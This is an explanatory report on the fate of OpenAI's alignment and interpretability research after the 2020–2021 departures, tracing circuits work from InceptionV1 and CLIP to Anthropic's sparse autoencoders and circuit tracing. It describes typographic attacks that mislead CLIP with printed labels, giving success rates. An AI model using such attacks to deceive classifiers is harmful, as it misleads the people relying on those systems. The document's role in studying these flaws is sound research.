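# What became of OpenAI's interpretability, debate, amplification and human-feedback research after the 2020–2021 departures

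## Who left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, and what research they led

Between December 2020 and early 2021, a group of researchers and managers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, now one of its main competitors. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and Chris Olah, who led its study of what happens inside neural networks. Paul Christiano left in the same weeks but founded a small non-profit instead. He had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their creators intend. Geoffrey Irving, who had led the work on a method called debate, had already gone to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2019.

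OpenAI's main alignment group had seven members at the time of the split, and none of them went to Anthropic. People often say that OpenAI's alignment research left with Anthropic, but that summary poorly describes who left.

### OpenAI's safety research before the split

In April 2019, OpenAI divided its technical safety work among four teams, according to the slides for the talk *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019). Olah's Clarity team tried to read the "thoughts" of neural networks. The Reflection team tried to learn what people want by asking them questions. Foresight studied how neural networks change as they grow, and Robustness studied what can still go wrong when the training objective is right. By late 2020, Reflection was OpenAI's main alignment group, and it was later renamed the Alignment team.

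Clarity worked on interpretability, which means explaining what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Nobody writes the rules that a network follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs come out right, and engineers cannot tell from those numbers why the network gave a particular answer. They can test its behaviour, but only on inputs that somebody thought to try. Interpretability researchers study what makes a given unit respond and what the units do in combination. Olah led this work at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Who is Chris Olah?*, highlights two projects from those years. Circuits looked for structures of neurons that a person could understand. The other project found neurons in CLIP, a model that connects text with images, that responded to one idea, such as Spider-Man, whether it appeared as a photograph,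 a drawing or a written word. Irving explains the safety motive in his slides, where researchers only look at the network for now and later train bad thoughts away or cut them out.

Reflection worked with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for tasks where people can recognize a good answer but cannot write down a formula for one. People compare pairs of outputs from a model, such as two summaries of the same article, and choose the better one. Researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This lets a limited number of human judgements guide a much larger amount of training. Christiano, one of the method's principal architects, told TIME that the first OpenAI project tried it on simulated robots and games, where reinforcement learning already worked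 well. Language models came next, at about the time OpenAI was training the first GPT.

The arrangement depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues point out in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* that paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson rewards lazy and wrong answers. Using lay judgement to reward an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics would do the same. Irving drew the problem as a graph with two curves, one for the reward a human predicts and one for the reward actually deserved. The curves match while the AI is weak and diverge once it passes human level.

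Scalable oversight is the name for methods of supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. The general idea is to let AI systems help with the supervising, and Irving's talk listed three ways to do it:

- Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a person who splits a question into parts and delegates them to copies of the model. The researchers then repeat the process with the improved model.
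- Debate trains two AI systems to argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, who picks the winner.
- Recursive reward modelling, which came from DeepMind, uses already trained models to help people evaluate the next model's outputs.

*AI safety via debate*, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), began the debate research at OpenAI. Within three years, the three were working for different organisations. Irving later recalled, in Filan's interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), that they had first moved into language models, the research behind OpenAI's best-known products, because they wanted to test safety methods in which people and machines talk a problem through.

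Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he and Amodei had disagreed about how well good behaviour would generalise. In 2018 or 2019, he said, Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving trusted generalisation less and expected something to shift between human-level and superhuman systems, where nobody has data. He said they had sketched this disagreement on blackboards at OpenAI.

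### The departures

| When | Who | Work at OpenAI | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, probably the second half | Geoffrey Irving | Led the Reflection team and the debate work | DeepMind |
| December 2020 (announced on the 29th) | Dario Amodei | Vice president of research; GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Anthropic |
| December 2020 | Chris Olah | Led the Clarity team | Anthropic |
| December 2020 | Jack Clark | Policy director | Anthropic |
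| December 2020 | Daniela Amodei | Safety and policy; earlier co-led the language project | Anthropic |
| Around the turn of the year | Tom Brown, Ben Mann | Engineering and research on GPT-3 | Anthropic |
| Around the turn of the year | Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan | Research on how models improve with size | Anthropic |
| January 2021 | Nicholas Joseph | Technical staff | Anthropic |
| Late January 2021 | Paul Christiano | Led alignment research on language models | Alignment Research Center |
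| February 2021 | Amanda Askell | Policy research; human side of the debate work | Anthropic |

Irving's departure date matters most because it shows that debate lost its leader separately from the split. He moved to an older laboratory about a year before Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he gave the year as 2019 but did not name the month. Barnes and colleagues list him among the four main researchers on debate experiments that OpenAI ran in the third and fourth quarters of 2019, so he probably left in the second half of that year.

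Work on debate continued after Irving left. Beth Barnes, whom he had hired to run experiments with human debaters, was still a researcher at OpenAI when Filan (2021) interviewed her about debate in April 2021. Askell first contributed to this research with *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), in which she and Irving argued that anyone who wants to train AI to do what humans want will have to study humans.

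The public record is thin for several of the others. Much of the roster comes from *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a discussion thread whose commenters compiled it from Twitter announcements and LinkedIn profiles. The months for Daniela Amodei, Joseph and Askell come from LinkedIn. Sources also differ on how many people left. OpenAI spoke of "a handful" of colleagues, Quiroz-Gutierrez counts seven, and Hagey and Jin (2026), in a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, say the two Amodeis left with nearly a dozen others. The smaller numbers probably cover only Anthropic's founders, and the largest probably includes staff who followed within weeks. The table lists ten people who went to Anthropic.

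Most of those ten had not been doing alignment research in the narrow sense. Brown and Mann had built GPT-3. McCandlish and Henighan worked on scaling, which is harder to classify. Irving's 2019 chart put scaling under safety because it helps people know when very powerful AI might arrive, but laboratories also use it to decide what to build next. Of the four lines of research that OpenAI's safety teams were known for (interpretability, RLHF, amplification and debate), only interpretability lost the head of its team to Anthropic.

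Christiano's departure is easy to confuse with theirs because it came at about the same time. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, says he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He has since joined the foundation's board. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection team. Both can be true, because Irving left in 2019 and a team can have a different head from the wider programme. On April 27, 2021, Christiano wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* that he was working full-time on the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit for alignment research.

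OpenAI soon filled the post. In the thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, one commenter wondered what alignment research remained there after Christiano left, and another replied that Jan Leike had recently joined to lead the alignment team. Leike came from DeepMind, so the two laboratories had in effect exchanged research leaders in a little over a year.

### What OpenAI said, and what those who left have said since

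OpenAI announced Amodei's exit on December 29, 2020, and gave almost no reasons. Its *Organizational update from OpenAI* (2020) says that he and some colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". It also quotes Amodei telling staff earlier that month that both sides shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks).

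In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Mira Murati had become senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called safety a company-wide priority and a key part of her new job. Murati planned to put models into products carefully, learn about safe deployment from the experience, and continue publishing research on the effects of AI. The announcement does not mention interpretability or debate, and it names no successor to Olah. Its closest reference to the old safety teams' work is a remark that OpenAI was learning how to align its models with human preferences.

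Christiano told TIME that his biggest reason for leaving was wanting to return to theoretical research, the subject of his doctorate, after four years of experiments. He said the departures of people he worked with also affected the timing, because he then had more to gain from collaborating outside OpenAI and less from talking to people inside it.

The usual explanation for why Anthropic's founders left is safety, and Quiroz-Gutierrez repeats it without qualification. The most specific evidence concerns OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft. OpenAI's charter contains a "merge and assist" clause, which promises that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that comes close to AGI first. Tech Brew, citing Amodei's notes, reports that keeping this clause was his top safety demand during the negotiations. Altman agreed to it, according to an April 2026 New Yorker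 investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes at length. The investigation reports that in June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei then read it aloud. Altman does not remember the exchange.

Hagey and Jin do not dispute the concern about safety, but they also describe years of quarrelling over power and credit, much of it involving Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. In early 2018 Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire him. Later, as research director, Amodei kept Brockman off the project that led to the GPT models. Toward the end of 2020 Altman went to Amodei's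 house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks he wrote a memo that divided AI companies into market companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, and public-good companies, which do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. His ideal was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market.

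The accounts conflict most plainly over a meeting that Hagey and Jin place a few months after November 2019. In the New Yorker's version, which draws on Amodei's notes, Altman told Dario and Daniela Amodei that a senior executive had warned him they were plotting a coup. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied saying so, and Altman then denied having made the claim. Hagey and Jin tell much the same story, but in theirs Altman accused the two of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. Altman says he recalls accusing them only of "political behavior".

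Safety and power could both explain the departures. People often leave companies because they don't want to work with someone, and the quarrel with Brockman alone might have been reason enough. But Amodei's demand to report to the board also makes sense as a safety demand, because he believed the chief executive had already abandoned the most important safeguard.

Hagey and Jin report fights over language models, credit and reporting lines, but none over interpretability, human feedback, amplification or debate. What happened to that research afterwards looks more like a side effect of who left than a decision about it.

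Neither Altman nor Amodei has added much detail since. Altman explained the loss of safety researchers in general by saying that "my vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, a remark The Decoder quoted from the New Yorker profile. Amodei told an interviewer in June 2026 that the way to resolve such a disagreement is for each side to go off and do its own thing, and that the market and public opinion would judge (Business Today, 2026). Lopatto (2026), covering the trial of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI live that year, reported that during cross-examination Altman heard a list of people who had called him a liar or a schemer, including both Amodeis. That questioning concerned Altman's credibility as a witness and is weak evidence about why anyone left in 2020.

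All of these accounts come from interested parties. Anthropic sells itself as the safer company, which gives its founders a reason to remember the split as being about safety. But some criticism of OpenAI has probably never been published. Irving wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that people with inside experience of OpenAI and a negative impression of it feel constrained in public, and conflicted if they work for a competitor, and that this applied to him.

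### Measuring how long OpenAI took to rebuild

Dates are easier to establish than reasons. The publication gap is the time between a research lead's departure and the first result published by a new OpenAI team in the same line of research. It starts in December 2020 for interpretability, when Olah left, in late January 2021 for amplification, when Christiano left, and in 2019 for debate. The result has to come from a new team because papers can be published after the people who wrote them leave. Olah's group published its work on the CLIP neurons in March 2021, after he had left OpenAI. Counting that paper would make the gap three months and hide the break-up of the team.

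A gap in publications can overstate a gap in research, because papers often appear many months after the work is done, and some work is never published, especially at a company with products to protect. For debate, the start of the gap is also unclear, because Barnes and others continued the work after Irving left. A long gap is therefore good evidence that OpenAI published nothing from a new team in that line of research, but weaker evidence that it did no such research.

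## Circuits research on image models at OpenAI

When Chris Olah left OpenAI in December 2020, the Clarity team was partway through trying to explain every piece of InceptionV1, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds and vehicles. It has about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to study in full, according to Distill, the online journal that published the project. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the neurons quite well, with roughly 80 per cent coverage of the early layers.

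A neuron here is a short calculation. It takes the outputs a₁, a₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and replaces a negative total with zero:

output = max(0, b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)

Training sets the weights. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. A weight means little without knowing what the two neurons respond to, so Olah planned to understand the neurons first and the weights afterwards.

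### Three claims about neural networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, published that March, set out the claims on which the project rested:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that a network represents internally. Formally it is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, though a single neuron is often enough.
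- Weights join features into circuits. A circuit is a group of features and the weights between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. Many of the circuits that the team studied had fewer than a dozen features.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks do different tasks. The name for this is universality.

Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative. They borrowed the format from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of those survive in modern biology, but the other, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might turn out to be wrong.

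Many researchers doubted that meaningful features existed beyond simple edges. They suspected that image classifiers relied mostly on texture and local patterns, and that people who reported a "dog neuron" had misread it. There was even less evidence for universality, and the OpenAI team described what it had as anecdotal. The team had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four well-known image models. High-low frequency detectors are neurons that respond where fine detail meets a smooth area, such as the edge of an object against a blurred background. A proper test would have to find the same features across several layers of several models, and then show that the same weights connected them.

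If universality holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features, and years spent studying InceptionV1 would help them understand its successors. If it mostly fails, they would have to focus on a few important models and hope that companies stopped replacing them every year.

### How InceptionV1 detects a curve

The team's most thorough explanation covers ten neurons in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer. Each responds to curved lines or boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels at a different orientation, and together they cover nearly all orientations. InceptionV1 learned to detect these curves even though its training rewarded only the correct category for the whole photograph.

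Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, describe how these neurons develop over the preceding layers:

1. Neurons in the earliest layers respond to edges and short lines at particular angles.
2. In the third layer, some neurons respond to small nested curves, and others to an edge with short lines sticking out of it. They respond best to one orientation, but also weakly to curves that face the opposite way, which the authors call an echo.
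3. In the next layer, mixed3a, more general curve detectors appear. They still have echoes.
4. The detectors in mixed3b respond to larger curves and have no echoes.

The weights between mixed3a and mixed3b explain most of that last step. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each earlier detector to each later one, with one weight for each nearby position in the image. When both detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc, with small negative weights or zeros around it. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for smaller pieces of curve heading in the right direction at each point on its arc. When the two have opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the total. These negative weights probably also remove the echoes.

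When two neighbouring curve detectors differ slightly in angle, their whole patterns of weights differ by the same rotation, so one explanation covers the whole family. Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors to respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes such as the rim of a cup.

The account is simplified. InceptionV1 computes each grid in two stages, and the team multiplied the two together, ignoring the step between them where the network replaces negative values with zero. There are also many small weights whose role nobody worked out.

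The same approach worked on more complex features. *Zoom In* also describes a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. One pathway detects heads facing left, another detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. A later neuron responds to heads facing either way. The researchers had not expected this, because the network could have relied on detecting eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

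### Testing the explanation

Curve-shaped weights look persuasive but can mislead, so the team tested the curve neurons in several independent ways.

Some tests examined only the neurons' behaviour. In feature visualization, a program repeatedly adjusts an image to make one neuron fire as strongly as possible. For these neurons it produced curves every time, even when the team set it to favour varied images. The photographs that made a neuron fire most strongly also contained curves at the expected angle. When the researchers rotated those photographs, one detector gradually stopped firing and the next one started. Computer-drawn curves raised the response to as much as 24 standard deviations above average, while straight lines and sharp corners had much less effect.

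Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each had excited the neuron under study. When the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always had a curve in it. The weak responses were less consistent, and they matter because most responses are weak. The researchers weighted each response by its size and frequency, and found that images he had labelled as curves or imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total. They attributed the rest to noise and labelling mistakes. A picture of what had excited the neuron often revealed a faint curve that Cammarata had missed after looking at hundreds of other images.

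That may well be right, but it relies on the network's internals to reject the human check on the network. The tests with drawn curves are better evidence because the researchers knew exactly what was in each image. Those tests also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes to a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

The team also ran tests that involved changing the network or building a new one. Olah reported that when the team removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the model misclassified animals that faced right. For curves, Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network by hand, following the team's explanation, without any training. The program covered hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared these artificial neurons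 with the real ones on drawn curves of many sizes and angles, and found that the responses roughly matched.

The rebuilt network is the best evidence. A mistaken explanation would be unlikely to produce a working curve detector, so the team had probably found the main algorithm. However, the original neurons might also do other things, which this test cannot rule out, and the small unexplained weights could still matter on ordinary photographs.

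The work was also slow. The team expected to need a week for the curve family and spent months on it. Cammarata and colleagues argued that this was less worrying than it sounds, because they had understood the basics at first glance and spent the months on detail. The detail may matter most for safety, though, because a person checking a model for dangerous behaviour wants to know about the rare second function that a first glance would miss.

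### Neurons with several meanings

Curve detectors were a favourable case because each has one meaning. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and Olah and colleagues called them a major challenge for the circuits programme. Their example was neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Feature visualization produced images with whiskers and furry legs in some places and shiny car fronts in others, with no common shape. This was evidence against the neuron detecting something that cats and cars share, such as a resemblance between eyes and headlights.

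Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and its value doesn't show which of them the network uses.

The team found a clue to why some neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already detected cars separately, so the mixing can't come from difficulty in telling cars and dogs apart. Because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, later layers can usually recover which one was present, and the network needs fewer neurons. The team called this superposition, and hypothesized that overlapping features in this way lets a network store more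 features than it has neurons.

The researchers hoped either to "unfold" a network into one with purer neurons or to train networks that never mixed features. In the 2020 talk, Olah still listed basic questions as open, including how common polysemantic neurons were and whether they could be detected automatically. Olah also asked whether some features stay hidden because they are only small parts of many neurons. This possibility was the most troublesome for the neuron-by-neuron plan, because a team could inspect all 10,000 neurons and never notice those features.

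### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

The team's last major result concerned CLIP, a newer model that OpenAI had announced in January 2021. One side of CLIP processes images and the other processes text, and OpenAI trained it to match pictures from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which Goh, Cammarata and colleagues published on March 4, 2021, examined the image side.

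The title refers to neurons like the Spider-Man one, which respond to one idea in several forms. Neuroscientists had reported similar neurons in people in 2005, including one that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. A face detector in InceptionV1, by contrast, responds to photographs of faces but not much to drawings or words.

Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from the last layer of CLIP's image side. They judged 76 per cent interpretable and 18 per cent polysemantic with recognizable parts, and could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent. Because the sample was so small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64 to 88 per cent. The researchers found neurons for emotions, regions, art styles and holidays. Every CLIP model they looked at had one for Donald Trump. They labelled about 650 images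 for that neuron, and more than 90 per cent of those that activated it most strongly were related to Trump. It responded more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence.

Ideas without a neuron of their own were harder to trace. Some were recognizable combinations of other ideas, as with "bored", which CLIP represents roughly as relaxed plus grumpy. But although CLIP could often recognize that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes name the neighbourhood, the team found no San Francisco neuron and no obvious combination of other ideas that represented the city. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the work, suggests that the information is encoded in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form.

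The researchers also found prejudiced associations. One neuron linked the Middle East with terrorism, and another that responded to immigration also responded to Latin America. A third responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. These findings gave interpretability a practical use, since a developer could look for such associations before releasing a model. They do not show how often the associations affect CLIP's behavior.

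The team did measure the effect of one flaw. Since the same neurons respond to a thing and to its name, a written label might override the picture. The researchers put wrong handwritten labels on common objects, and CLIP often classified the objects by their labels. They called this a typographic attack. For a larger test, they wrote a program that printed a word at eight fixed places on a photograph. In one example, CLIP's top guess for a picture of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5 per cent. With "pizza" printed over the picture, CLIP gave "pizza" 83.7 per cent and "Chihuahua" 1.5 per cent.

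The attacks' success rate varied widely with the text used. Adding the word "trash" to 1,000 photographs made CLIP classify them as "waste container" 95.4 per cent of the time. "Shark" produced "great white shark" 62.2 per cent of the time, and three dollar signs produced "piggy bank" 36.4 per cent of the time. The most successful attacks reached 97 per cent while changing only about 7 per cent of the pixels.

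Interpretability deserves only part of the credit for this discovery. According to the contribution notes in Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford, CLIP's developer, first noticed that the model was learning to read and later proposed the attacks. Studying the neurons helped the team explain the flaw and find more examples of it. The team found the attacks for piggy banks, waste containers and Siamese cats by looking at which neurons were sensitive to text, but it found others, including pizza and shark, by trying category names until some worked.

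Multimodal neurons also appear outside CLIP. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports them in language models trained only on text before being connected to an image system. Altering those neurons could remove a concept from the model's caption. This fits the universality claim but falls far short of showing that CLIP and these language models contain the same circuit.

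### What became of the team, its tools and its journal

Nine people wrote the Circuits thread, a series of Distill articles that began with *Zoom In*. Seven of them also worked on the CLIP article, which listed affiliations as of March 2021.

| Author | Part in the research | Affiliation in March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | Began the circuits work in 2018 and led the team | None listed; left to co-found Anthropic |
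| Nick Cammarata | Lead author of the curve articles | OpenAI |
| Gabriel Goh | Found the first recurring circuit pattern; led the CLIP work | OpenAI |
| Michael Petrov | Built tools; found the Spider-Man neuron with Goh | OpenAI |
| Chelsea Voss | Co-wrote *Curve Circuits*; tested the typographic attacks | OpenAI |
| Ludwig Schubert | Analysed high-low frequency detectors; built tools | None listed |
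| Shan Carter | Built tools and designed figures | Observable |
| Ben Egan, Swee Kiat Lim | Co-authors in the thread | Not authors of the CLIP article |

Only Olah clearly went to Anthropic in the split. Carter had left OpenAI by the time of Olah's 2020 talk and later took part in Anthropic's research. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* lists both Carter and Olah as authors on Anthropic's 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing*. The lead authors on the curve and CLIP articles were still at OpenAI in March 2021. OpenAI had lost Olah, who started the research and mentored the others, but it had kept much of the expertise, at least for a while.

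Olah did not take the image work to Anthropic either. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he and Olah decided to apply interpretability to language models when they left OpenAI. At least five of the nine articles in the thread came out after Olah's departure, starting with one on high-low frequency detectors on January 27, 2021, but these were largely the old team finishing its work. Like the CLIP article, they don't end the publication gap.

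Lucid, a software library for feature visualization, was open source and dated from Olah's time at Google, so researchers on both sides of the split could keep using it. OpenAI kept Microscope, its online catalogue of neurons and the images that activate them. In March 2021, OpenAI added every neuron on the image side of one mid-sized CLIP model to the catalogue and released that model's weights so that outsiders could study it.

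Distill lasted only a few months longer. On July 2, 2021, its editorial team announced a one-year hiatus and warned that it might become indefinite. The volunteers who ran the journal were burnt out, and they disliked mentoring authors whom they might then reject. In the journal's early days, they sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving a single submission. Olah and Cammarata helped draft the announcement, which does not mention the split. According to Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025), nothing has replaced the journal.

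Existing threads could continue during Distill's hiatus, but the Circuits thread stops at nine articles. The team had planned three articles on curve detectors. The thread includes the first two, on how the detectors behave and how the network builds them, but not the third, which would have compared them across models to test universality.

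## Circuits research on language models at Anthropic

Olah's work at Anthropic began with transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3 and Anthropic's own model, Claude. The first major result, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, came out in December 2021, a year after the split. Olah did the core research with a new team of Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson, none of whom had written for the Circuits thread at Distill. Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph and Ben Mann, who had also come from OpenAI, helped build the software for the research.

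Author lists give a rough idea of how that team grew. The 2021 paper has 25 authors, but many of them, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, worked in other parts of what was then a small company. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., March 2025) has 27 authors, eight of them listed as lead or core contributors. Anthropic was far larger by then, so most of the 27 probably worked on interpretability.

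### How a transformer continues a pattern

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention heads move information from one position to another. The neurons are in separate layers, called MLPs, which process each position independently.

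Elhage and colleagues began with very small transformers that had one or two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. They showed that each head does two jobs that researchers can study separately, choosing which positions to look at and choosing what to copy from them:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the residual stream at position i. The network converts the scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which add up to 1 for each position i. Multiplying W_QK and W_OV by the matrices that turn tokens into numbers and back gives tables of how one token affects another. A person can read these tables directly, much as the OpenAI team had read the grids of weights between curve detectors.

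One-layer models contained simple rules for completing phrases. If "keep" appears earlier, the model raises the probability of "mind" when the current token is "in" and of "bay" when it is "at". A researcher can predict from the weights alone that a head with both rules will also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because it copies the same information from "keep" in both cases.

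With two layers, the models formed what Elhage and colleagues called induction heads. Suppose the text is "Ms Petrova sang. Ms", with each word as one token and the full stop ignored. The model predicts the next token like this:

1. A head in the first layer looks back one position. At "Petrova", it adds a record that the previous token was "Ms".
2. A head in the second layer, working at the final "Ms", looks for an earlier position with that record. It finds "Petrova".
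3. The same head copies "Petrova" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

The rule works even for a name that never appeared in training. A single layer of attention heads can't carry it out, because when those heads search the text, the position of "Petrova" doesn't yet contain information about the token before it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, which is a model's ability to improve its predictions using text it has already read. In models of many sizes, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models showed the same improvement. Removing the heads from small models took away much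 of their in-context learning. For large models with MLPs, the evidence was mainly that the two changes happened at the same time, so some other change during that period could have caused the improvement.

The framework's main gap was MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. When the team studied them, it found the same problem as in InceptionV1, where single neurons responded to unrelated inputs. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

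### Why features might share space

Superposition was the team's leading explanation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested whether it could happen at all in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks that squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list h and then try to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

In the smallest case, a network has one number, h, to hold two features. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and b is zero. The network could store the first feature and ignore the other. It could also store the first as +1 and the other as −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is present, the sign of h identifies it, and the network recovers it perfectly. If both are present, they cancel out and the network loses both.

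If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, ignoring one feature gives an average squared error of p, and having them share space gives 2p². When p is 0.8, sharing is worse, with an error of 1.28 compared with 0.8. When p is 0.05, sharing gives an error of 0.005, a tenth of the 0.05 from ignoring one feature. Features that are rarely present can share space with little error because they are rarely present at the same time.

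A network can represent five features in two dimensions by assigning them directions 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, the readings along the five directions are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each and replacing negative values with zero leaves only the correct feature. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a larger test, with 400 features and 30 neurons. When features were common, the network represented one feature per neuron and left out the other 370. As features became rarer, it began to represent multiple features with the same neurons.

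These experiments showed that superposition is possible and sometimes efficient, but they couldn't show that it caused the polysemantic neurons in real models. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, a network could store two features in two neurons as their sum and their difference. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

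The team first tried to train a network whose neurons were easier to interpret. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues changed how neurons in the same layer compete. This raised the share of neurons that people could readily interpret from about 35 to about 60 per cent, with little loss of performance. However, the change seemed to make some features easier to see by making others less active and harder to find.

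### Sparse autoencoders

The other option was to leave the model alone and separate its features afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of a very large dictionary. It takes a list of activations x and computes feature strengths f, then uses them to rebuild x:

f = max(0, W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

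loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of W_d is the direction for one feature. Researchers have to fix the length of the columns or include it in the penalty, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns to compensate.

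In October 2023, according to the index in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The model had 512 neurons, and the team's main dictionary had 4,096 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences, neither of which corresponded cleanly to a single neuron.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024). Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, learned from the residual stream at one layer halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and these accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Some features responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, much like the CLIP neurons.

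Changing the features also changed what Claude wrote. For 24 hours, the public could use a version of Claude that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer because Anthropic had added the feature for the bridge to its representation of every word. In *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, Lee (2024) wrote that the research might be useful because the team had also found features related to deception, racism and biological weapons. The research was also unusual because it examined a model that people used in real applications.

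The dictionary was far from complete. About 65 per cent of its 34 million features never activated. Claude could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. They estimated that finding every feature with the same methods would take much more computing power than training Claude did.

### Tracing circuits through Claude

A dictionary shows which features are active at one point in a model, but not how earlier features produced later ones. The image work had been about circuits because it traced those connections. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues published *Circuit Tracing*, which described a method for recovering these connections, and Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

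They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activations it receives, but a transcoder predicts what the MLPs will output from what goes in. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. To study one prompt, the researchers keep the attention weights as they were in the original run and add a correction for whatever the substitute gets wrong. The direct influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

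influence of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The result is a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the predicted word. The researchers remove the weakest connections, group features with similar meanings, and check the graph by changing those features in the original model.

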